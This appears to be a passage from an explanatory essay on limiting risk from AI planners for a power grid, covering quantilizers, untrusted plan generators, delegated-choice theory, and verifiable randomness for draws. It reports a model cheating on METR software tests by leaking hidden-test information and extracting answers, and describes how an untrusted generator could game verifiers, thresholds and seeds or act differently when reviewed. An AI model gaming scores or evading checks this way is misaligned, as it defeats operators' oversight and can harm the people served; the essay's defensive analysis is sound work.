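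Suppose the grid operator wants an expected saving of exactly £600,000 over two weeks, and each week the agent can choose a plan that saves nothing, £250,000 or £1.2 million. The agent prefers the £250,000 plan because it is the least unusual. It can run this plan for certain in the first week, because an expected saving of £350,000 is still achievable in the second. Running the same plan again would fall £100,000 short, so in the second week the agent runs it with probability 89.5% and the £1.2 million plan with probability 10.5%. With a target range of £500,000 to £700,000, it could run the £250,000 plan in both weeks. Narrow targets can therefore force extreme actions near the end, when there are few ways left to make up a shortfall.

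The freedom in the first step leaves room for safety criteria. Dima and colleagues propose one called disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent failed or tried to cause disorder. If each action leads with certainty to a different future, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about. A state with 1,000 possible futures scores 6.9 nats, and one with a million scores 13.8. Avoiding high scores works against the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe, because states that leave more outcomes open now count as worse. It should also count against building a powerful helper, provided the model represents what the helper could do.

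Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from human operators. A designer might also prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, which discourages reaching an average by mixing extreme outcomes.

Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing or minimizing any of these criteria, because the agent would then be optimizing an imperfect measure again. They suggest choosing action a with a probability proportional to

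exp(−β × Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a))

where gⱼ(a) is how badly the action does on criterion j, αⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and β sets how strongly the criteria affect the choice.

Criteria that look only one step ahead can cause the extreme actions they were meant to prevent. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep the remaining target near the middle of what is still reachable, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change small, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two. Disordering potential avoids this weakness by taking the whole future into account.

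The design differs from a satisficer's. If the top of the target range is the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as a form of satisficer, but the range shrinks as it goes, and later ranges may end below the maximum. The agent isn't a quantilizer either, and it has no ratio bound unless the designer adds one.

The guarantee assumes a finite environment whose probabilities the agent knows and in which no state recurs. A designer can ensure the last condition by including the date in the state. Dima and colleagues haven't proved how long it takes to find the reference policies, but their experiments on random environments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of measurements. Once the agent has those policies, the remaining preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and a detailed model of a national grid has far too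 many for this to be practical. Dima and colleagues also report early signs that reinforcement learning could approximate the reference policies when there is one measurement.

The guarantee also covers only the average values of the listed measurements. An agent could meet the target by getting another system to maximize something that nobody measures. Preventing this requires a further rule against causing others to maximize, which raises the same problem of definition that Armstrong's commenters ran into.

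### Language models with bounded targets

Some developers give a language model a target in plain words and let it act over many steps. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini keep to such targets in four simple text simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time.

In the simplest test with a bounded target, the model had to keep one number close to a set value. At each step it could add any amount, and then the number changed randomly by between −5 and +3, so the model needed to add about 1 per step on average. It earned a point for each unit added, but lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target whenever that distance was more than 10. Adding 10 every step would earn 10 points a step, but by the end the number would be about 900 too high and the model would lose about 9,000 points a step.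 Another test had two such numbers, each with its own target and reward. The models saw all the rewards and the full history at every step.

Both models largely succeeded with one number. With two numbers, both models repeatedly drove one number far past its target, and one model did so at an accelerating rate. Some runs succeeded throughout, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. The history was still far from filling the models' context windows, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the failures.

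Maximizing made the models miss the target and lose points, so this isn't Armstrong's mechanism, in which maximizing is an easy way to reach the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the runaway behaviour could be self-imitation, in which a model repeats its own past actions instead of responding to their consequences. They also describe the failures as systematically resembling those of runaway optimizers. This is weaker evidence, because they identified the patterns partly by reading logs, and in another test GPT-4o mini harvested too little of a renewable resource. Both models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

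*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested a related skill: whether models that search with tools stop when they should, based on their own judgments of the evidence. When told the stopping rule, the models followed the evidence only partly. When told their budget, they stopped at the deadline. When they were allowed to answer without evidence, one model answered 55% of a set of questions before seeing any real result, although the source would have started working again after three failures. Telling the models more affected when they stopped much more than why they stopped.

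Neither experiment let a model rewrite itself or build a helper, so the evidence for Armstrong's argument is still theoretical. The results do suggest that a satisficer's target or cap on draws may fail after many successful steps if it exists only in the model's instructions. A short trial would miss this. An operator can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program count the draws, compare each score with the target and end the search, while the language model only proposes plans.

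## When an untrusted AI supplies the options

Every limit on risk so far is a multiple of the residual risk r, which is specific to one source of plans. Suppose an untrusted AI instead supplies a list of 100,000 plans that all pass the verifier and all leave homes cold. A uniform draw from that list does hidden harm every time, even though its ratio bound is 1, the lowest possible. The bound still holds because r for this list is 100%.

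Clean reviews of an earlier source are not evidence about the new one. An ordinary base distribution contains harmful plans by accident, but an untrusted generator may produce exactly the harmful plans that the specification fails to exclude.

### A list from two sources

Suppose 99,000 of the verified plans come from a source the operator has reviewed, with r at 0.01%. The other 1,000 come from an untrusted generator and have the highest forecast savings.

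| Rule | Chance of running an untrusted plan | Limit on the risk of hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1% | 1.01% |
| Draw from the top 10% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Draw from the top 1% | 100% | None |

The limits come from the ratio bound. Let e be the untrusted generator's share of the base distribution. In the worst case all its plans are harmful, so a single draw does harm with probability at most e + (1 − e)r. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, so

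risk ≤ (e + (1 − e) × r) / q

For best-of-n, n replaces 1/q. When e is 1%, the untrusted plans account for nearly all of the limit, so further reviews of the trusted source barely change it. To keep the 1% quantilizer's risk below 2%, the operator would have to hold e to about 0.01%, which is ten plans in the whole list.

The share e that matters is the untrusted generator's share of the plans that pass verification. Suppose the generator submits only 1% of the candidates, but all of them pass, while the trusted source's plans pass 10% of the time. The generator's share of the verified set is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. If it can submit as many plans as it likes, e has no useful limit.

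### Copies and near-copies

The easiest way to gain a larger share is to submit the same plan many times. If the 1,000 untrusted plans are copies of one plan, merging them cuts e from 1% to about 0.001%. But a generator can easily avoid exact copies. For example, choosing whether to shift each of 20 batteries' charging by one minute gives 2^20, or about a million, different plans with practically the same effects.

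A bad rule for merging near-copies can help the untrusted generator. Suppose the operator groups similar plans and then draws a group at random. The 99,000 trusted plans resemble one another and fall into 500 groups, while the generator has spread its 1,000 plans over 1,000 groups. The chance of drawing one of the generator's plans rises from 1% to 67%. Merging also distorts a sample from a trusted distribution, because a plan that comes up often should count more than once.

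Counting each source's submissions is more reliable than merging copies if the operator knows where each plan came from. The operator gives each source a fixed total probability and divides it among all that source's submissions, including copies.

### A generator that knows the threshold

A satisficer is even easier to exploit. With a target of £461,000 and a cap of 20 draws, the earlier limit on the risk was 0.2%. A generator that knows the target can submit a single plan that saves £461,001, and the operator runs it on the first draw, so the cap has no effect. An auditor who estimates the ratio bound by counting draws would see one draw per decision and conclude that the rule was as mild as a random draw.

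Adding honest sources helps little if they rarely reach the target. Suppose each draw comes from one of five sources, chosen uniformly at random. Four are honest and reach the target 1% of the time, while the untrusted one always reaches it. The untrusted source makes only a fifth of the draws, but it supplies the accepted plan 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 96%, of the time.

Keeping the target secret is a weak defence. The generator can submit the plan with the highest savings it can find, or work out the target from the plans the operator runs over several weeks.

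### Delegated choice

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies and regulators since the 1970s. A principal, such as a manager, lets an agent who knows more but has different goals choose or propose a course of action. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this literature to AI advisers and warns that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to sign off.

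The reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the basic model to Bengt Holmström's 1978 thesis. In that model, the principal can't pay the agent for good choices and can only limit what the agent may choose. Under some conditions, the best limits form a single range, which should be wider when the agent's preferences are closer to the principal's. An operator who has no idea what an AI generator is optimizing for can't apply this rule, except by keeping the range narrow.

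Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a principal who can check the proposed project but doesn't know which others the agent could have proposed. Their earlier working paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), illustrates this with mergers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm could make either of two mergers. The first adds £90 million to profits and costs consumers £30 million, and the second adds £50 million to profits and benefits consumers by £40 million. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first, worth £60 million overall. If the regulator blocks every merger that hurts consumers, the firm will propose the second, worth £90 million. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter rule blocks it and the £60 million gain is lost.

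Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would be worth having. The rule should be stricter the more a project benefits the agent. Under some further conditions, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. For the grid, this suggests tightening the specification when a generator becomes able to search more plans, even if nothing else about it has changed.

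Randomness can help here too. *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by that work, has two projects. Project A is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal, and is always available. Project B is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal, and is available 70% of the time. Only the agent knows whether B is available.

| The principal's rule | Average payoff to the principal |
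|---|---|
| Accept either project | 10 |
| Accept only B | 70 |
| Accept B always, and A 77% of the time | 72.3 |
| Choose directly, with full knowledge | 73 |

Under the third rule, the agent expects 0.77 × 9, or 6.93, from proposing A and 7 from proposing B, so it proposes B whenever B is available. The principal's random refusals remove the agent's incentive to hide the better project and reduce the principal's expected payoff only slightly.

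### What a threshold can guarantee

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a principal loses by delegating the search. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent draws n candidates independently from one distribution.
- Each candidate has a value to the principal, which is never negative, and a separate value to the agent.
- The principal knows n and the distribution of the first value, and sees that value correctly for the one candidate the agent proposes.
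- If the principal rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

Some threshold then always gives the principal, on average, at least half the value of the best of the n candidates, however badly the agent's preferences conflict with the principal's. If the two values are independent and vary continuously, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The first part is simplest to prove when the principal can set the threshold θ so that at least one candidate exceeds it exactly half the time. Let S be the sum, over all candidates, of the average amount by which each exceeds θ, counting shortfalls as zero. The best candidate is worth at most θ + S on average. Under the threshold rule, the principal gets at least θ half the time. When only one candidate exceeds θ, the agent has to propose it, so the principal also gets its whole excess. For any candidate, the others all fall short at least half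 the time, so these excesses add at least S/2. The total is at least (θ + S)/2.

In the grid example, suppose a generator draws 100 verified plans at random and proposes one. The best of the 100 saves £519,000 a week on average. The operator should accept only plans that save at least about £498,000, a threshold that at least one of the 100 meets half the time. Even if the generator always proposes the acceptable plan with the smallest saving, the operator saves about £291,000 a week on average, or 56% of the average for the best plan.

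In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half the average value of the best candidate. Suppose ordinary candidates are worth 1 to the principal, and 1% of the time the agent also finds one worth 100, which the agent likes less. The best candidate is then worth about 2 on average. If the principal accepts ordinary candidates, the agent always proposes one, so the principal gets 1. If the principal refuses them, it gets 100 1% of the time, which also averages 1.

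Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that the operator gains nothing in this model by asking for more than one proposal. For any rule that lets the agent send a long list or other messages, some rule that accepts or rejects a single proposal leads to the same result. The proof covers rules without randomness, and the two-project example shows that a random rule can do slightly better. Still, a long list from a single generator gives the operator much less choice than it appears to.

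The theorem does not protect against hidden harm, because it assumes that the principal sees the proposal's true value. The grid operator sees only forecast savings, so a plan that saves £500,000 by leaving homes cold clears the threshold. The plan's true value is also negative, which the theorem rules out. The third problem is that an AI may design a plan to pass instead of drawing candidates at random. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) calls it standard in this literature to take the set of available options as given.

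Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, with weaker results. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a version in which the principal can't see a proposal's value and has to permit or forbid actions in advance. No rule can then guarantee a fixed share of the best outcome. With a single agent, the same is true of any rule that ignores the candidates' distribution. An operator who knows nothing about a generator's candidates therefore can't expect a well-chosen threshold to make up for that lack of knowledge.

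### Scores that rise without better work

AI models already raise their measured scores without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup.

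In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, and notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

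This is strong evidence that a high score can come from flaws in the scoring system instead of good work, though it concerns software tests and not power grids. A weekly plan could get an inflated score by discharging batteries in an hour that the forecasting software counts twice when the clocks change. If 1% of the plans on a list had scores inflated this way, they could fill the entire top 1%. The hidden tests also show why an operator shouldn't let a generator submit repeatedly and see the results, since each result can reveal something about the scorer.

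### Comparing the defences

The table compares five arrangements for the grid. In the first four, the rule has a ratio bound of 100. Trusted sources have an r of 0.01%.

| Arrangement | Limit on the risk | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted source supplies the plans and the AI only scores them | 1% | The AI can't add plans or influence the draw |
| Untrusted plans make up 1% of the list, and the operator ranks all plans together | None | |
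| The operator picks the untrusted source 1% of the time, then ranks plans within the chosen source | 2% | The operator knows which source wrote each plan |
| The operator draws plans from the generator's own distribution | 100 times the generator's r | The generator behaves the same in reviews and in use |
| Three models have to agree, with R = 4 | 0.04% | Two of the three are safe, and their outputs overlap |

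The first arrangement is the simplest to defend. Because the ratio bound doesn't depend on the score, an AI that ranks the most harmful plans first could raise the risk to 1% but no higher. The operator should accept only a score for each numbered plan, because an AI that can return a "corrected" plan is generating plans again. The drawback is that the list never includes the AI's own ideas.

Limiting a source's share works much better after ranking than before it. In the second arrangement, the 1% quantilizer can turn an untrusted source's 1% share of the options into a 100% chance that one of its plans runs. In the third, the untrusted source's plans run 1% of the time however high they score, and the trusted plans add at most 1% to the risk. The limit fails if one generator can pose as several sources. It also allows about one untrusted plan every two years, which is too often if a single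 plan could do irreversible damage.

To draw from a generator's known distribution, the operator must run the model and sample separate answers at random, instead of letting the model choose what to submit. If the operator asks for 100 plans in one answer, that answer is a single draw from a distribution over lists, and reviews of separately sampled plans provide little evidence about it. The operator also needs control of the model itself, and reviews have to sample the behaviour that will occur in use, which is a demanding assumption for an advanced model. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that can recognise a review could behave differently during one.

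A principal can make several generators compete or make them agree. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe results in which competing agents, each of whom gains only if the principal picks its proposal, bring the principal close to the best outcome as the number of agents grows. But those results assume that the principal can judge the proposals. If generators compete on forecast savings, the winner may be the first to find the heat pumps.

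Agreement is a better safeguard against a single bad generator. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues limits the risk to R times that of the safe models. It also limits the secret information an answer can carry to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4, although the total grows with repeated use. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in one of the three models gains little, because the other two won't respond to it. The algorithm is weaker against prompts that break the safety training of many models at once, and against harms that all the models share. For example, three generators that each learned to maximize savings could easily agree on a plan that leaves homes cold.

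Safe models may also agree too rarely for the algorithm to be useful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds that bad models can make this worse by giving safe answers very low probabilities, which makes unsafe answers relatively more likely to get through. The risk still stays within R times that of the safe models, but the algorithm returns nothing more often. The paper's proposed repair is to choose one of the rejected candidates if all R rounds fail. This adds at most (1 − Z)^R to the risk, where Z is the chance that a round accepts its candidate. If Z is 1% and R is 100, that is 37%. When models rarely agree, an operator is therefore safer using the original algorithm and falling back on an existing human-made plan in the weeks when it returns nothing.

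## Who supplies the random numbers, and how to check them

Every limit on risk given so far depends on the draw being random. Computers usually draw by feeding a starting number, called a seed, into a program that always gives the same result for the same seed. Anyone who can choose the seed, or predict it before the list of plans is final, can influence which plan runs.

### Retried seeds and missing bits

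In the grid example, a random draw from the verified set picks a harmful plan 1 time in 10,000. If someone who wants a harmful plan to run can try seeds in private, 10,000 tries will find one about 63% of the time. A laptop can make that many tries in a moment. Anyone who later repeats the draw with the published seed will get the published plan, so repeating the draw won't reveal the private tries.

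Redrawing is dangerous even if nobody wants harm, because an operator who redraws whenever the savings look disappointing is running best-of-n without recording n.

A source can also be weak without any retrying. A seed of k bits has 2^k possible values, and a perfect source gives each one a probability of 2^−k. Suppose a source is d bits short, meaning that it can make some values up to 2^d times as likely as that. (The remaining k − d bits are the source's min-entropy.) This gives a random draw a ratio bound of 2^d, so

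chance of harm ≤ 2^d × r

If the random numbers are missing ten bits of randomness, the limit on risk grows by a factor of 1,024. For a random draw, it rises from 0.01% to about 10%, and a rule with t = 100 no longer has a useful limit.

If the software takes a 32-bit seed from the clock, in seconds, the seed has only 604,800 possible values in any given week, or about 19 bits. The missing 13 bits raise the limit on the risk of a random draw to about 71%. The same formula applies to retrying, because K tries have a ratio bound of K, as in best-of-n. Ten thousand tries therefore lose up to 13.3 bits.

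### The 1969 draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, the United States held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put the 366 possible birthdays into capsules and drew them from a glass bowl. According to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*, the government later called up men born on the first 195 dates drawn.

*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes an account of the preparations for the 1970 draft lottery that the officer in charge confirmed as basically correct. Two officials filled the capsules month by month and used a cardboard divider to push each new batch into the earlier ones. This mixed the January capsules with the others 11 times and the December capsules only once. The officials then poured the capsules from the box into the bowl. Nobody stirred them there, and the people drawing usually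 took capsules from the top.

Statisticians noticed the bias within weeks by averaging the ranks for each month. In a fair draw, every month should average about 183.5. January averaged 201.2 and December 121.5, so men born in December were much more likely to be called early. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) gives a simpler test. Of the first 183 dates drawn, 109 were in the second half of the year and 74 in the first half. Fewer than one in 2,000 fair draws would produce a split this uneven.

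Officials had made the same mistake in 1940, when they poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about 100. Fienberg reports that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10^41 lotteries.

The 1969 lottery's bias was fairly mild by the missing-bits formula. Dates in the second half of the year were about 1.2 times as likely to come up early as in a fair draw, which a source missing a quarter of a bit could produce. Statisticians could detect the bias because one lottery gave 366 results. The grid operator gets one result a week, so it would need about two years of draws to have an even chance of detecting an equally strong bias toward one half of the list with the usual significance test. The test could not detect a single rigged draw, because one draw leaves no pattern.

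*How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) describes how the statistician John Tukey helped repair the lottery. "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result," he wrote in draft testimony for the Senate. He argued that randomness has to be judged from knowledge of the process.

Tukey also recommended combining several random devices. If two people each toss a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, the result is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. His proposed lottery matched each date at random with a number from 501 to 866, then matched those numbers at random with the ranks 1 to 366. The draft authorities adopted a new procedure for the next lottery, which passed Starr's test.

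### The order of the steps

An operator can prevent most tampering by doing four things in a fixed order:

1. Publish a numbered list of the verified plans, with their scores, q, the rule for ties and the program that turns a seed into a plan. If the plans are confidential, the operator can publish a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that nobody can match with a different file. Without this step, someone who has seen the seed could move a favoured plan to the winning position, or adjust q until it wins.
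2. Name one future seed by its source and exact time, and wait for it. If the operator could use any seed from the past day, and the source published one every minute, that would allow 1,440 tries. The chance of getting a harmful plan through would rise from 0.01% to about 13%.
3. Turn the seed into a choice without rounding bias. Otherwise, some plans come up more often than the rule allows.
4. Publish the seed and the result, so that anyone can repeat the draw and compare the result with the plan that ran. Otherwise, the operator could quietly run a different plan. The record should include cancelled draws, because cancelling a draw after seeing its result is another way to retry.

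The seed has to be unpredictable as well as uniform. Suppose the list is sorted by forecast savings, and an untrusted generator can predict that the draw will pick position 417. It can then adjust a harmful plan until the plan ranks 417th, even if the list is published before the seed. An unpredictable seed prevents this, but it doesn't help if the generator has filled the whole list with harmful plans.

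Rounding bias can be large. For example, a 1% quantilizer might use ten random bits, which give a number from 0 to 1,023, to pick one of 1,000 plans. If the program divides that number by 1,000 and uses the remainder, the numbers from 1,000 to 1,023 also select the first 24 plans. Those plans become twice as likely as the others, and their ratio bound rises from 100 to about 195. To avoid this, the program can discard any number above 999 and take the next ten bits. It can also start with 64 bits, which makes the bias smaller than one part in 10^16.

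Rounding can do more damage if the plans have unequal probabilities. For example, rounding every probability up to the next millionth makes a plan with a probability of one in a billion 1,000 times as likely.

An operator who uses one seed for several draws should hash it with a different label for each draw. Otherwise, the draws for twenty regional grids with lists of the same length would all select the same position.

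### Where the seed can come from

If the operator generates the seed, outsiders have to trust that the operator didn't try several and pick a favorite. Several parties can instead generate it together by commit-and-reveal. Each party picks a secret number and publishes its hash, and once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers. The seed is the sum of the numbers, wrapping around to zero after the largest possible seed. As with Tukey's coins, the seed is uniform if at least one party picked at random.

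The last party to reveal its number can work out the seed before anyone else and then refuse to reveal. If the others continue without that number, the last party has chosen between two seeds. Ten parties working together could choose among 2^10, or 1,024, seeds by deciding which of them refuse, which could remove ten bits of the seed's randomness. One remedy is to run the existing human-made plan whenever anyone refuses. The last party can then block a draw but can't make any other plan more likely.

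A verifiable delay function is another way to remove the last party's advantage. It takes a long time to compute, even on many processors, but anyone can check the result quickly. If the operator gives everyone ten minutes to reveal and puts the sum through a function that takes an hour, the last party has to decide whether to reveal before it knows the seed, unless its hardware is at least six times as fast as the operator expected.

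A verifiable random function needs only one party to generate the output. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues specify versions in *RFC 9381*, an informational internet document rather than a formal standard. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the output, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. NCC Group's *Reviewing Verifiable Random Functions* explains that the output has to be unique for each input. Some ordinary digital signatures include a random element, so a signer could sign the same message repeatedly until the result suited them.

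The key holder can still privately compute the outputs for many inputs. If the input includes the list of plans, the holder can reorder the list and try again. The holder could also generate 10,000 keys and publish the one that gives the most convenient output. An operator should therefore publish the key before the input is known and use an input that nobody in the organization controls.

Public randomness beacons can supply that input, or the seed itself. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, time-stamps and signs each value, and includes the hash of the previous one, so it can't change an old value without detection. It could still choose a new value before publishing it, so users have to trust NIST. The beacon format in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) is still a draft.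 According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, each value in this format also commits the beacon to its next one. A beacon therefore can't adjust its next value after seeing another beacon's, which makes it safer to combine their values.

The drand beacon spreads trust across a group of organizations that includes Cloudflare and several universities. Each member holds a share of a secret key, and a minimum number of them, the threshold, must cooperate to produce the signature that becomes the random value. The signature is the same whichever members take part, so a member can't change the value by refusing to sign if enough others do. But according to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls more than the threshold knows the whole sequence of values. Such an attacker could arrange a list of plans so that a future seed selects the one they want.

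An operator can combine the two beacons by fixing the list, waiting for a NIST value, and hashing it with a later drand value to get the seed. Someone inside NIST could choose the NIST value but wouldn't know the drand value. An attacker who knew all of drand's values in advance still wouldn't know NIST's when the list closed. The seed is safe unless the insider and the attacker work together.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a beacon called CURBy that divides the work in a similar way, so that no single party controls the result. The University of Colorado first publishes the rules for analysing the data. NIST then measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart and posts a hash of the results. The university commits to all the inputs before drand releases the seed needed to turn the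 measurements into 512 uniform bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded. The guarantee of randomness doesn't rely on a detailed model of the quantum devices, but it assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that the measurement settings are independent of the devices, and that the timing and recording equipment is accurate and secure.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, obtained certified random numbers over the internet from a quantum computer they didn't have to trust. They sent it random quantum circuits and required answers within about 2.2 seconds on average. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. They collected 30,010 answers and used supercomputers to check 1,522 of them. Against an adversary with four times Frontier's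 power, they certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy, about 4% of the bits the machine returned.

This guarantees that the numbers are fresh, so a provider can't sell an old list it has already shown to someone else. But the output was only about one bit per second, and the guarantee covers a limited set of cheating strategies. Liu and colleagues say that these and other assumptions limit immediate use. The grid operator needs about ten bits a week to choose among 1,000 plans, so beacons are more practical.

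### Checking a language model's draw

If the base distribution is a language model, the operator also needs evidence that the plans are an unfiltered sample from it. Someone could generate 10,000 plans and publish a convenient 200. To prevent this, the operator should fix the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of plans before the first seed appears, then derive each plan's seed from that first seed. The operator then uses a later seed to choose among the best-scoring plans.

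A provider that runs the model on its own computers could still cheat by ignoring the seeds. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation was done correctly, but they are slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about a month. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proving only a sample of a model's layers, and covers models with up to 70 billion parameters. Both of its authors work for TrueOpen, which intends to use the protocol in a commercial network, so independent tests would be valuable.

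Running the model again with the same seed and comparing the texts is an unreliable check, because the texts often differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, although the model was set to always take the most likely token.

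Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for small differences. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. A common way to sample is to add random noise, determined by the seed, to each logit and take the token with the highest total. The verifier feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise, and calculates

margin = highest total − total for the token in the text

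If the provider followed the seed, the margin is usually zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "on" and 14.19 for "off", and the text contains "off". The margin is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the total for "off" were 9.20, the margin would be 5.00, which is too large for rounding to explain.

The verifier caps very large margins and averages the margins over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each setup. The table shows roughly how many tokens the verifier needed to tell cheating or faulty setups from honest ones, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

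| What was wrong with the provider's setup | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for the largest model on mixed hardware |

For 4-bit compression, the AUC was above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

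The wrong-seed result matters most for a random draw, because many other tests check only whether a text is typical of the model, and a plan picked from 10,000 honest samples would pass them. Karvonen and colleagues also fooled one such test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model. Their second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal state and detects 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. But it can't detect retrying either, because a provider can write any text, run the correct model on it and submit a record that matches perfectly.

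Karvonen and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of outputs, which is enough to detect a fault that affects all of them. But an operator who checks 10% of the plans will miss a single swapped plan 90% of the time. Checking every plan costs a dollar or two a week, if the operator draws 200 plans weekly of 2,000 tokens each and running the model costs a few dollars per million tokens.

An average can also hide a small edit. Changing a single "on" to "off" in a 2,000-token plan barely moves the average margin, although it could switch off the heating in thousands of homes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several measures, including some that give more weight to rare, large deviations. For a power grid, the verifier should check the largest margin in every plan.

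The allowance for rounding gives a provider some room to retry. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. Suppose that in a plan of 1,000 tokens, rounding could tip the choice between two tokens at 20 positions. A provider could then produce up to 2^20, or about a million, texts that would all pass the check, the equivalent of 20 missing bits. If those texts vary as much as fresh draws do, and 1 draw in 10,000 is a harmful plan, at least one of the texts would almost certainly be harmful. Finding one would take only about 10,000 runs.

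Removing this freedom requires exact repetition. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that gives identical results as long as the model, the program and the type of hardware stay the same. The verifier can then reject any text that differs by even one token. The operator could also use the published seeds to generate the plans on its own trusted computers, and run those plans instead of the provider's. Both approaches require the model's weights, as does DiFR. An operator who buys plans from a company that keeps its weights secret has to rely on that company, or on an auditor with access to the weights, to check the draw.
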